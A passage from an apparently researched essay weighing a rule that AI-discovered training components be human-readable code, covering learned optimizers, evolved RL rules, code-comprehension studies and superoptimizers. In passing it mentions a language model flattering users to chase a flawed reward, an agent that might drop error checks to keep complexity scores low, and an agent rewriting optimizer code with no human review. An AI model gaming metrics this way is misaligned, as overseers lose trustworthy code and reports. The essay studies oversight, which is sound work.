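Oh and colleagues found that DiscoRL's extra predictions capture information about important events a moderate time ahead, such as large rewards and changes in how randomly the agent will act. This finding describes what information the agents have, but not how the meta-network turns that information into an update or when the update will go wrong. The rule is therefore neither readable nor, in the sense used here, explained.

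There are also reasons to doubt that DiscoRL shows the future of the field. People chose the meta-network's inputs and outputs, which rules out radically different ideas about how an agent might learn. The meta-gradient improves the update rule in many small steps, which seems unlikely to lead to a new concept. Some of the hardest problems in reinforcement learning also lie outside the update rule. A language model that flatters its users is maximizing a badly chosen reward, and a better update rule would only help it do so faster. When the paper appeared, researchers in the field seemed to favor language models that write code, because these can try varied ideas much as a research community does.

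Oh and colleagues compared DiscoRL with learning rules designed by people, not with the best program that an automated search could find using the same amount of computing. Their result therefore doesn't give a firm figure for the performance lost under a code-only rule.

### Learned optimizers after VeLO

Optimizers offer better evidence because several teams have compared learned ones with tuned formulas. VeLO, from 2022, was the largest attempt at a learned optimizer. Training it took 4,000 TPU-months, about ten times the computing used for GPT-3, according to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026). VeLO beat Adam on a wide variety of tasks but stopped working well on models above about 600 million weights.

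Moudgil and colleagues trained an optimizer, Celo2, in 4.5 hours on a graphics processor, using four sets of images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. They then used it to train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a task about a million times larger. Training stayed stable, and Celo2 did better than a tuned AdamW and was competitive with Muon.

Much of Celo2 is ordinary code. A small network computes a change for each weight, Muon's matrix operation reshapes that change, and a written formula scales it to a standard size. The user chooses the learning rate, and AdamW handles the weights that don't form a matrix. Moudgil and colleagues found that the network worked on large models because its output was set to a standard size. A developer under a code-only rule could keep everything except the small network, which would leave something close to Muon.

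The loss from the rule is then roughly the difference between Muon and the best optimizer of this type. Huang, Thérien and colleagues measured this difference at three model sizes in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026). They improved Celo2's training by having it first imitate Muon and by restarting practice runs from late stages, where learned optimizers often fail. The improved version beat a well-tuned Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon did better on a model with 1.3 billion. Three sizes are too few to establish a trend, but frontier developers train models far larger than 1.3 billion weights.

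In a less favorable test of Celo2, Choi and colleagues compared it with an untuned Adam on 12 small tasks and found it about 6% worse overall, while VeLO was 4.5% better and their own optimizer 5.3% better. Celo2 leaves the learning rate to the user. Moudgil and colleagues tried seven rates for each task, while Choi and colleagues used recommended settings, which may explain much of the difference in results. Tuning momentum, one of the oldest written methods, also brought it within about 1.5% of Choi and colleagues' optimizer overall.

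They also report that their optimizer tied with Adam on a larger language model, BERT-Base, with both reaching a loss of 7.410. A version with one twenty-fifth as many weights had reached about 3.5. Both large runs therefore probably stalled early, in which case the tie is not evidence about which optimizer is better.

For optimizers, then, a developer who follows the rule currently gives up little or no performance at the scale that matters. The optimizers that developers disclose are also consistent with this.

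### Evolved update rules in 2026

Two teams have recently used language models to evolve reinforcement learning rules as code, which is the alternative to DiscoRL that a code-only restriction would allow. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) deliberately made the problem hard by forbidding the standard ingredients, such as learning to estimate future reward, so that the search would have to find something else. Each candidate went through 25 training runs, five on each of five tasks. One generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a search of ten generations took about 1,200 GPU-hours.

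The two best rules both learn a model of the environment and use it to plan a few steps ahead. On ten tasks, the better of the two beat the best standard algorithm on three, tied on two and lost on five. The margins were large in both directions. On a simulated swimmer, one rule scored 248, while PPO, a standard algorithm, scored 95. On a walking robot, the same rule scored 1,604, while SAC, another standard algorithm, scored 4,595.

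Even these results somewhat overstate how well the evolved rules perform. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the rules' constants after the search and scored every algorithm by its best point in each training run. The evolved rules often performed somewhat worse by the end of a run. A developer who needs a dependable rule would still choose SAC for the walking robot.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) started from working versions of SAC, PPO and an older algorithm, DQN, and let a language model change five parts of the code, first one at a time and then together. In each search, they screened about 230 candidates with short training runs and fully tested only the best five. This took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with 1,330 for fully testing every candidate.

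Every search improved on its starting program, and the typical gain for SAC was 39.8% over 17 tasks. But Li, Ge and colleagues had written that starting program themselves. When they repeated nine of the searches from well-known open-source versions of SAC, the typical gain was 2.6%, compared with 20.1% on the same tasks when starting from their own version. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, evolution raised the score of their version from 5,094 to 9,054, while the open-source version scored 11,002 before any evolution.

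Some of the largest gains also rest on very few runs. On one robot-arm task, the evolved program scored 141 times as high as the original. Its three training runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so the program worked once and failed twice. Li, Ge and colleagues also chose each winning program using the same three-seed test scores they report, which favors programs that got lucky on that test.

The code did help them understand a weak result. On Ant, evolution gained only 1.4%. When they read the winning program, they saw it still used the ordinary squared error where nearly every other winner had switched to an error measure less sensitive to extreme values. They concluded that the search had explored too little, started again from the open-source version, and gained 27.3%. They could not have told from the score alone whether the search was poor or the task had no room for improvement.

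Neither team tested its programs against DiscoRL, so the performance given up in reinforcement learning has not been measured. A gain of 2.6% over good existing code suggests that code search is not yet finding a rule that far surpasses what people have written. DiscoRL apparently has found such a rule, at least on Atari.

### Whether the gap will grow

Learned rules improve when they are trained on more environments, but environments take a lot of work to design. To avoid that work, Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, used small random neural networks as environments instead of games. Gaspard trained one DiscoRL-style rule on sixteen of these networks, and it is unclear whether longer training would make such a rule competitive. If it did, developers could generate as many environments as they wanted, and the gap in reinforcement learning could widen quickly.

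Code search works better when a better language model writes the code. Sygkounas and colleagues ran the same search with two language models, only twice with each. The best rules from GPT-5.2 reached fitness scores between 0.65 and 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1, while those from Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47, so the ranges don't overlap despite the few runs. A better model improves every future search at no extra cost to the laboratory, whereas DiscoRL has to be trained again to benefit from new environments.

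Language models may also remove one advantage networks have had, the ability to adapt to the run in progress. In *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 watched a training run and rewrote the optimizer's code as it went. On a small language model for Amharic, the standard recipe ended at 83.48 bits per sentence and the agent at 81.11 (lower is better). A simple search over learning rates brought the standard recipe to 80.89, and the agent, starting from that tuned recipe, reached 80.73. Tuning therefore removed most of the agent's advantage. In one image-generation run, the agent's roughly 100 decisions cost $6.42, on top of about $510 for training.

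Every version of that optimizer was readable code, but training continued while the agent was thinking, and nobody checked its edits before they went into use. A laboratory that required a person to approve the edits would have to slow the agent down or stop using it, so some of the performance lost under the rule would come from the review.

On this evidence, the gap for optimizers will probably stay small, because good formulas exist and learned optimizers already get most of their performance from them. The gap for reinforcement learning rules could grow. The gap is hardest to predict for components with many inputs, because the main evidence is o3-mini's failure with OPEN. A laboratory could easily repeat that test with a current model, and the result would be more informative than another comparison on simple optimizers.

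### What a gap means when competitors don't follow the rule

A developer can convert a gap into extra computing and then into time. Suppose a competitor's learned optimizer reaches the same loss in 10% fewer steps, but each step takes 4% longer. The competitor's run takes 0.90 × 1.04 = 0.936 of the time, so a developer limited to code needs 1 / 0.936 = 1.068 times as much computing for the same result. If progress multiplies what a given budget can achieve by k every year, an extra cost of g delays the developer by

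ln(1 + g) / ln k years.

If human-readable code needs 6.8% more computing (g = 0.068) and progress halves the computing needed each year (k = 2), the delay is about 35 days. Faster progress would shorten the delay. Similar gaps in five independent components would compound to require 39% more computing, a delay of nearly six months.

A developer with a year's lead could accept either delay, but one that is a month behind could not easily accept even the first. It would have a strong reason to abandon the rule or apply it only to components where the performance gap is close to zero. The optimizer is currently such a component, so a rule that covered only optimizers would put almost no one at a disadvantage.

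A growing gap is more dangerous than a large but constant one. A constant gap of 39% leaves the developer six months behind as long as progress continues at the same rate. But if the competitor's rule improves every year with new environments and the developer's does not, the delay grows, and the developer can't remove it with a single purchase of more hardware. The formula also fails if a network makes something possible that no available program can do at any price.

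Developers under the rule can measure the performance they give up, and they have some ways to limit it. Oh and colleagues released the weights of Disco103, so anyone can measure how far their own written learning rule falls short of it. The draft rule also lets a laboratory train its own networks for comparison or distillation. Repeating these comparisons every few months would show whether the gap is constant or growing. The laboratory should decide how large a delay it will accept before the first test, because people who want to drop the rule will be able to cite any bad result.

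## Testing whether people understand a program

A laboratory that gives up performance for understandable code should check that people understand it. Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of their algorithms themselves. Two better methods are to have a computer calculate a score from the text of the code, which takes a fraction of a second, or to give people the code and test them, which takes hours. The quick method would be enough if its scores predicted how people do on the tests.

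### Three scores for a ten-line function

This Python function averages the gradients that are above a limit. It contains a fault, which none of the scores below will reveal.

```
def mean_large(layers, limit):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for layer in layers:
        for gradient in layer:
            if gradient > limit:
                total = total + gradient
                count = count + 1
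    average = total / count
    return average
```

Cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976, is the number of independent paths through a function. To calculate it, draw the function as a graph in which the nodes are blocks of code and the edges are the possible steps from one block to another. With E edges and N nodes, the score is

M = E − N + 2.

This function has 8 edges and 6 nodes, so M = 4. Counting the branch points (two loops and one condition) and adding one gives the same result faster.

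SonarSource, a company that makes code-checking tools, created the cognitive complexity score. It considers McCabe's score a good guide to how hard code is to test but a poor guide to how hard it is to maintain. Cognitive complexity adds one point for each break in the linear flow, such as a loop or a condition, and another for each level of nesting around it. A condition inside two nested loops therefore scores 6, with 1 point for the outer loop, 2 for the inner loop and 3 for the condition. If the two loops and the condition came one after another, they would score only 3, while McCabe's score would still be 4.

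Halstead effort, from 1977, depends on the number of symbols. Let N₁ be the total number of operators and N₂ the total number of operands, and let η₁ and η₂ be the numbers of different ones. Then

volume V = (N₁ + N₂) · log₂(η₁ + η₂)

difficulty D = (η₁ / 2) · (N₂ / η₂)

effort = D · V.

Tools differ in what they count. Suppose a tool treats keywords and signs such as = and + as operators, counts each `for ... in` as one operator, treats names and numbers as operands, and ignores punctuation. The function then has 14 operators of 8 kinds and 23 operands of 10 kinds, so V = 37 × log₂ 18 ≈ 154, D = 4 × 2.3 = 9.2, and the effort is about 1,419.

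Now replace every name with a single letter:

```
def a(b, c):
    d = 0
    e = 0
    for f in b:
        for g in f:
            if g > c:
                d = d + g
                e = e + 1
    h = d / e
    return h
```

Most readers would need longer to work out what this version is for, but all three scores stay the same because they depend on the code's structure and how often each symbol occurs. Only the average line length changes in the table below. It falls, which would wrongly suggest that this version is easier to read if short lines count as readable.

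| Version | Cyclomatic | Cognitive | Halstead effort | Characters per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 6 | 1,419 | 26 |
| Single letters | 4 | 6 | 1,419 | 16 |
| Fault repaired | 5 | 7 | 2,137 | 24.5 |

The function divides by zero if no gradient is above the limit. Adding two lines that return 0 in that case fixes the fault but makes all three complexity scores worse. An agent that had to keep its scores low would have a reason to leave out such checks.

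It could also move the inner loop into a separate function. The two functions would have cognitive complexities of 1 and 3, so the total would fall from 6 to 4, but the program would do the same work and a reader would have to look in two places. A cap on any of these scores therefore adds little to a code-only rule, though reviewers can still use a sudden jump in a score to decide where to look first.

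### What experimenters ask people to do

*A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) lists the usual ways to study comprehension. Experimenters ask programmers for information about a program, for opinions such as a better name for a function, for their confidence that they understand it, or for edits to the code. The ten-line function can illustrate the common tasks:

- *Predict the output.* For the layers [1, 5] and [3, 8] and a limit of 4, the answer is 6.5, the average of 5 and 8.
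- *Find the fault.* A reader has to notice the possible division by zero.
- *Change the behavior.* The function ignores a gradient of −8, however large it is in size, and a reader could be asked to include such gradients.
- *Answer questions.* An experimenter might ask what `count` is for, or when the function returns a value below the limit (never).

Experimenters usually also record how long each answer takes. A person who finds code hard can often compensate by reading more slowly, so a correct answer after ten minutes is weaker evidence of clear code than the same answer after one minute.

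None of these tasks requires an explanation in the sense used here. Someone can predict every output of `mean_large` without knowing whether averaging the large gradients helps train a model.

### How well the scores predict understanding

In *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, Buse and Weimer (2010) asked 120 students to rate the readability of 100 Java snippets from 1 to 5. The snippets averaged 7.7 lines. The 12,000 ratings agreed moderately well, with a typical correlation of 0.55 between one student's ratings and the group's average.

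Buse and Weimer then trained simple classifiers to predict whether the average student found a snippet more or less readable, using features such as line length and the number of names per line. The best were right 75 to 80% of the time. The output of one of them correlated with the average rating at 0.71, higher than the typical student's ratings did. Line length was among the strongest predictors, but the average length of names was a weak one, so such a classifier might well rate the single-letter version of `mean_large` as more readable.

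Readability in this sense was almost unrelated to cyclomatic complexity, which mostly followed function length. Functions that the classifier rated as less readable were more likely to have needed bug fixes. But the students only gave their impressions, and nobody checked whether they had understood the snippets.

Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically Assessing Code Understandability*, tested whether people understood Java methods from real systems. They gave 63 participants, mostly students but including 13 professional developers, up to eight methods each from a set of 50. Each method was 30 to 70 lines long. Participants could browse the surrounding code and the web, and clicked a button when they thought they understood a method. The method then disappeared and they answered three questions, about the meaning of a name, the purpose of a call within the system, and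 the purpose of an outside library.

Scalabrino and colleagues used 444 such evaluations to calculate how well 121 metrics predicted understanding. The metrics covered the code, its documentation and the reader's experience, and included cyclomatic complexity and Buse and Weimer's features. No metric had more than a weak correlation with any measure of understanding. After they removed near-duplicates, 51 of the remaining 73 metrics had no correlation with any of the measures. Models that combined metrics did somewhat better, but the best were still wrong by about one question out of three on average.

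Participants were also unreliable judges of their own understanding. They claimed to understand a method in about 69% of the evaluations. In about 20% of all evaluations, they claimed this but answered at most one question correctly. More than a quarter of the claims were therefore wrong, which is a problem for any review process that ends with a person's approval.

Cognitive complexity has done better than older metrics, at least at predicting how long people take to understand code. Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner (2020), in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity*, collected about 24,000 evaluations of 427 code snippets from ten earlier studies, including the two above. They calculated each snippet's cognitive complexity and correlated it with the studies' results.

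| Measure | Studies | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Rated understandability | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

If the score worked perfectly, the first correlation would be 1 and the others −1. People took longer over snippets with high scores but were almost as likely to answer correctly, probably because they spent the extra time they needed, which a reviewer in a hurry may not do.

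These results come from small pieces of code. In nine of the ten studies, the median snippet had a cognitive complexity of 4 or less, so even `mean_large`, with a score of 6, is more complex than most snippets in those studies. A correlation found on such snippets may not hold for a training program of 630 lines.

### Measuring effort in the brain and the eyes

The brain data in the table came from Peitek and colleagues, who scanned 16 students while they worked out the output of 12 Java snippets. Some regions of the brain become less active when a person concentrates, so stronger deactivation indicates more effort. Muñoz Barón and colleagues report that higher Halstead scores went with more concentration, while higher cyclomatic complexity went with less. Lines of code had the weakest relationship to concentration. Peitek and colleagues warned that their sample was small and that they had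 not designed the snippets to test metrics.

*Source Code Comprehension* (2023) recounts that Peitek and colleagues also made the first attempt to combine such scans with eye tracking in a study of code. Eye tracking is more practical for a laboratory than scanning. In *NRevisit* (2025), the number of times a programmer's eyes returned to a region of code correlated at 0.91 to 0.99 with mental load measured by electrodes on the scalp. An ordinary computer camera may be enough to count these returns, so a reviewing tool could show which lines take readers the most effort. But effort doesn't reliably measure comprehension, because a reviewer who wrongly believes that a function is simple will look at it once and move on.

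### Understanding code that a machine wrote

The text of AI-written code looks about as readable as that of human-written code. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) compared readability scores for AI and human code on the same tasks. On tasks from real software, the language models' code scored higher than the human version in 51 to 65% of cases. On programming puzzles their advantage was smaller, and GPT-5's code scored lower than the human code.

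People's understanding of code also depends on whether they took part in writing it. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method alone, produced another with a chatbot's help, and read only the task description for a third. Oertel and colleagues then planted four faults in each of the participant's two methods and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, and asked the participant to find them.

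| Code | Faults found | Average time | Wrong markings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 2.4% |
| Written with a chatbot | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 3.4% |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 12.7% |

The disadvantage of using a chatbot was modest and only just statistically significant, and the chatbot saved about ten minutes of programming. The last row is more relevant to automated research, where a reviewer has neither written the code nor asked for it line by line. Participants in that situation took twice as long as with their own code and still missed a third of the faults, in methods far simpler than an optimizer. They also knew the code had faults, which a reviewer normally doesn't know.

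Memory explains part of the difference. Participants said they remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in methods they had written themselves and 34% of those they found in the chatbot's methods. Self-ratings were somewhat useful, since people who rated their understanding higher found faults faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings rated both methods the same, and ten admitted checking the generated code only superficially, including one who considered the work done once the tests passed.

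Code can pass its tests even if the programmer doesn't understand it. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025), programmers extended an existing code base with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. Copilot improved their work but not their comprehension. The best program passed all 13 tests, but the participant who produced it scored 5 out of 13 on comprehension. Other studies have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues summarize an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 developers learned a new Python library. Those who had AI help did worse on a quiz afterwards, especially if they had let the AI write the code. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference among 21 participants.

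### Language models as judges of readability

Since people are slow and simple metrics ignore names, a laboratory might use a language model to rate the code. A model can at least rate `gradient` as a better name than `g`. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) found that language models showed promise in judging whether names and comments fit the purpose of the code, but their scores varied between identical runs in about 9 to 15% of cases.

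Models' ratings of code also agree poorly with people's, which is a bigger problem. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), three frontier models rated code snippets that people had also rated. The models' agreement with the pooled human ratings was only 0.17 to 0.19, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A human rater compared in the same way agreed significantly more. Older readability models have a similar weakness. In *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), 390 programmers rated 120 AI-generated snippets, and their ratings had only a limited correlation with the models' scores.

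A better way to check any judge of readability, human or machine, is to make code harder to read on purpose and see whether the rating drops. *Back to the Future* (2026) includes such a test for a new readability model, along with 1,100 snippets rated by people. A laboratory could test its own code this way by changing variable names to single letters or deleting comments. If an AI judge gives the single-letter version of an optimizer the same score as the original, the laboratory should not use that judge to approve optimizers. Even a perfect judge would only predict what people say about code, and what Scalabrino and colleagues' participants said was often wrong.

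### Searching for a simple program and then reading it

Scores computed from a program's text are more useful for choosing among programs that do the same job. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, used AlphaEvolve to find programs that predict a player's moves in repeated rock-paper-scissors. The data came from 411 people and four language models playing 300-round games against simple bots.

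The search looked for programs that predicted the moves well and had low Halstead effort. It produced a set of programs on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other program was both simpler and better at predicting. Many of these predicted about equally well but differed greatly in complexity, so Wang and colleagues took the simplest program whose fit was within 0.005 of the best. Fit is roughly the probability that a program gave to the moves actually played, so guessing scores 0.333. The program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, and the 0.005 tolerance is only about 3% of its advantage over guessing.

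Wang and colleagues then read the programs. All of them learn the value of each move and keep a model of the opponent. The program for human players stores three numbers about the opponent, one for each move. The programs for the two Gemini models store nine, because they track which move tends to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 stores 27, because it uses the previous two moves. Gemini and GPT-5.1 also won more often than people did, and Wang and colleagues suggest that their richer models of the opponent are the reason. A neural network trained on the same data predicted no better than the programs, and no one would have gotten this hypothesis from it.

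This summary leaves out some details of the code. In the program for human players, the three numbers are weighted frequencies. Recent moves count more than old ones, and a move counts more if the program attaches a large value, positive or negative, to the result of that round. A reader can find this weighting in two lines of code, but finding it doesn't show whether it matters for the predictions.

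Halstead effort only partly explains why these programs are clear. It would have been just as low with single-letter names, but the language model that wrote the code was instructed to use descriptive ones. Wang and colleagues also removed some comments by hand to make the programs easier to read. They report that including Halstead effort in the search improved interpretability, but they didn't test this on other readers. They describe the programs as hypotheses about how the players think, because a program can predict moves well without working the way the player does.

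### Asking reviewers to predict experiments

Research code offers a test that most software doesn't, because anyone can remove a part, train a model again and see what happens. Someone who can explain a program should be able to predict the result. The test would work like this:

1. List possible changes to the program, such as removing a term from a formula or doubling a constant.
2. Pair the changes at random and ask reviewers which one in each pair will hurt the score more. Give them the code and a description of the task, but no results.
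3. Run all the experiments, several times each, and drop any pair whose difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs.
4. Count each reviewer's correct answers.

The pairs are necessary because predicting whether a single change hurts would be too easy. In the tests of VAD-CFR, the game algorithm that AlphaEvolve found, removing any one of five mechanisms made it worse, so a reviewer who always answered "worse" would have had a perfect score. With pairs in random order, a reviewer who guesses is right half the time.

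VAD-CFR also provides a good pair of changes to compare. A reviewer relying on its name would expect removing the volatility adjustment to hurt performance on new games more than removing the delay before averaging starts, but removing the delay hurt more.

A language model can help write the list of changes. Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to list the ideas in each program and mark which ones could be removed or replaced with something simpler. For their program that models human play, one pair of changes might be counting all rounds in the opponent's history equally and removing the bias toward repeating a move.

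The testers must delete comments that give away results, such as a note that a term is crucial. They should also give a second group of reviewers the list of changes without the code. If that group does equally well, the scores come from general experience with machine learning rather than from reading the program.

Reviewers can also state how sure they are. If a reviewer gives probability p to the correct answer, the penalty is (1 − p)². Answering 50% every time gives a penalty of 0.25 per pair. A reviewer who is 90% sure is penalized 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, so this score exposes the false confidence that Scalabrino and colleagues found.

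### How many pairs and reviewers

Suppose that a reviewer who understands the program is right with probability p. To detect this 80% of the time, while letting a guesser pass at most 5% of the time, the test needs about

n = ((1.645 · 0.5 + 0.84 · √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

pairs. For p = 0.75, this gives 23. The pass mark is 16 correct answers, which a guesser reaches 4.7% of the time and a reviewer with p = 0.75 reaches 80% of the time. Weak understanding is much harder to detect. If p is only 0.6, the test needs about 150 pairs.

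Each change should appear in only one pair, because a reviewer who luckily guessed the ranking of ten changes would get many of their 45 possible pairs right. So 23 pairs require 46 changes. Testing each change with three of autoresearch's five-minute runs would take 11.5 hours in total on one graphics processor. This would be far too expensive for a large model, so the laboratory would have to test reviewers on a small version.

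A short program may not have 46 parts and settings to change. If it has only enough for eight pairs, one reviewer needs seven correct answers to pass, and a reviewer who answers each pair correctly with probability p = 0.75 would pass only 37% of the time. Three such reviewers would give 24 answers and need 17 correct, which they would achieve about 77% of the time if their mistakes were independent. But reviewers who learned the same rules of thumb tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the group's result less certain.

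A laboratory could require five reviewers to pass separately, because one reviewer's success doesn't show that others can understand the program. In Scalabrino and colleagues' data, understanding varied slightly more between readers of the same method than between methods read by the same person. If only half of all competent programmers could pass, five chosen at random would all pass once in 32 attempts. But with 23 pairs, five reviewers who each have a 75% chance of getting any given pair right would all pass only a third of the time. With 40 pairs and a pass mark of 26, they would all pass about three-quarters of the time. Forty pairs require 80 changes, or 20 hours of five-minute runs, and at two minutes per pair each reviewer would need 80 minutes.

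This much effort makes sense for an optimizer that will train every model for the next year, but not for each of the 23 edits from a single night. A laboratory can check more quickly whether reviewers can read the code by planting faults for them to find. If they find the faults but can't predict the results of the experiments, they can read the program but don't know why it works, and nobody should rely on it in conditions where it hasn't been tried.

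## Explaining code that can be read but not understood

Programs that people can read but cannot explain existed before AI-written code. Since the 1980s, programmers have used superoptimizers, which search for the shortest or fastest instruction sequence that computes a given function. The result may be only four instructions long, each defined exactly in the processor's manual, yet an experienced programmer can read it and have no idea why it gives the right answer.

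### Four instructions for finding a sign

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a program that tries every sequence of instructions from a chosen list, shortest first. It stops at the first sequence that computes the same function as a given program, so the result is the shortest possible with those instructions. The number of sequences grows exponentially with length, and finding a 12-instruction result took several hours.

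One of the test functions was the sign of a number x, which is 1 if x is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. A compiler needed nine instructions for this. Massalin estimates that most programmers would need eight, because they would compare x with zero and jump to different parts of the program. The search found four instructions with no comparisons or jumps. They use two storage slots, d0 (which starts with x) and d1, and the carry, a single bit that records whether the last calculation overflowed or had to borrow:

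```
add  d0, d0     d0 = d0 + d0
subx d1, d1     d1 = d1 - d1 - carry
negx d0         d0 = 0 - d0 - carry
addx d1, d1     d1 = d1 + d1 + carry
```

The answer ends up in d1. Each line is clear, but the purpose of the whole only emerges from working through examples.

| After | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| add | d0 = −10, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = 10, carry 0 |
| subx | d1 = −1, carry 1 | d1 = 0, carry 0 | d1 = 0, carry 0 |
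| negx | d0 = 9, carry 1 | d0 = 0, carry 0 | d0 = −10, carry 1 |
| addx | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Doubling x moves its sign bit into the carry. The second line turns the carry into −1 for a negative x and 0 otherwise, whatever d1 contained before. The third line is needed only because it sets the carry whenever x is not zero, and the program never uses the number it computes. The last line doubles d1 and adds the carry, which gives −2 + 1 for a negative x, 0 + 0 for zero and 0 + 1 for a positive x.

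Massalin first checked candidates by comparing their logical formulas, which was exact but could check only 40 programs per second. Running the candidates on test inputs raised this to 50,000. For the sign function, the test inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every whole number from −1024 to 1024. Massalin then inspected the surviving programs by hand and never found a wrong one.

A small change to the program shows why the inspection was necessary. If the third instruction were `neg`, which ignores the incoming carry, the program would still pass all of those tests but fail for one number, −2,147,483,648, the lowest that fits into 32 bits. Doubling turns that number into 0, so the program would return −2.

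People also learned reusable tricks from the results. The first two lines of the sign program also appear in Massalin's program for absolute values. Another short sequence finds the smaller of X and Y by computing X − Y, replacing the result with 0 unless it is negative, and adding Y. Massalin considered this better understanding of how instructions work together one of the most interesting outcomes. Massalin recommended using superoptimized code for small sections of a program whose overall logic a person has written.

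### Proof without explanation

Exhaustive search cannot handle much longer programs. In *Stochastic Superoptimization*, Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012) gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program and searched at random. Their system, STOKE, changes an instruction or swaps two, then scores the program on its errors and estimated running time, with lower scores being better. It always keeps a change that lowers the score. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes keeps one that raises the score.

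To check correctness, STOKE first runs each candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the wrong bits in the output, which distinguishes a nearly correct program from one that is far from correct. If a candidate passes all the tests, a theorem prover looks for any input on which it differs from the original. If the prover finds one, that input becomes a new test. If it shows that none exists, the candidate is correct.

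In one case, STOKE rewrote a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Its version has 11 instructions, is 16 lines shorter than the compiler's best and runs 1.6 times as fast. It is also slightly faster than the version experts wrote by hand. Schkufza and colleagues compared STOKE's code with the compiler's and found the reason for the speedup. The compiler's code splits the multiplication into four smaller ones and adds the pieces, much as a person multiplies 47 by 36 on paper, whereas STOKE's uses one processor instruction for the whole multiplication.

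The prover had already checked the routine's answers, so nobody needed this explanation to trust them. But the proof does not cover speed. Anyone who wants to know whether the routine will stay fast on another processor needs to understand where the speedup comes from.

STOKE's version also contains the instruction `mov edx, edx`, which copies a value onto itself. On this processor, it also clears the upper half of a 64-bit register, and the routine would be wrong without it. A reviewer who didn't know this might think the instruction was useless and delete it.

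### AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind's AlphaDev used a neural network to guide the search. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) treated programming as a game in which each move adds one instruction. AlphaDev earned rewards for sorting test inputs correctly and for keeping the program short or fast. Its routine for sorting three numbers has 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human-written version they compared it with.

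AlphaDev's correctness check ran each routine on test sequences and compared the outputs with the correctly sorted versions. Ullrich and Hack explain in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* (2024) why a few tests can be enough. Routines of this kind contain no constants, so they can only compare the inputs with each other. Three different numbers have only six possible orders, and a routine that sorts 1, 2 and 3 from all six will sort any three different numbers.

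Mankowitz and colleagues worked out afterwards why one instruction was unnecessary. Given numbers A, B and C, the human version first puts B and C in order and later computes the smallest number as min(A, B, C). By then B is no larger than C, so min(A, B) gives the same result.

Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, put the deleted instruction back and found that the routine was correct with or without it. The instruction copies the smaller of A and C into a register that still holds A. If B is no larger than the copied value, a later instruction overwrites it. Otherwise, the copied value is the smallest of the three numbers. Since B is no larger than C, that number must be A, which the register already held.

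Justine, who writes a C library, had more trouble with the published code. Justine translated the new fragment into real assembly language and ran it on 3, 1, 2, and it returned 2, 1, 3. A comment in DeepMind's C++ version seemed to explain the failure: the fragment assumes that the last two numbers are already in order. But 1 and 2 are in order. Tracing the translated instructions shows that they need the last two numbers in descending order, and they correctly turn 3, 2, 1 into 1, 2, 3. So an expert read a handful of instructions and accepted an explanation that did not fit the one example tried.

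Claims about the best possible program also need checking. Mankowitz and colleagues report that they searched roughly 10³² programs and proved that no routine for sorting three numbers has fewer than 17 instructions. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023), published the following month, gives one with 14 instructions, which uses a loop, and one with 15 and no loop. The proof presumably covered only the instructions and rules that AlphaDev could use. Under similar limits, Ullrich and Hack also find a minimum of 17 (11 instructions plus six for loading and storing), and they used an ordinary laptop to list every routine of that length. A laboratory with such a list could pick the routine that is easiest to explain.

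Neri's 15-instruction routine uses two steps from Massalin's sign program. It subtracts a register from itself to capture the carry, then packs the results of three comparisons into one number by doubling the register and adding new carries. A small table gives each input's final position for each value of that number. Neri also wrote a plain C version, which compilers turn into 18 instructions. AlphaDev's shorter routine took 6 to 29% longer to run, depending on the processor and compiler.

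### A heuristic with ten useless lines

A sorting routine is either correct or not, but most code from automated AI research is like a heuristic, which can work better or worse. No prover can check such code against an exact specification.

FunSearch, the program-search system that preceded AlphaEvolve, produced heuristics for bin packing. In this problem, items arrive one at a time, each must go into a bin with enough room, and the aim is to use as few bins as possible. A heuristic scores every bin and puts the item into the highest-scoring one. Among the standard heuristics, BestFit picks the fullest bin with room, WorstFit picks the emptiest bin in use, and FirstFit picks the first bin with room.

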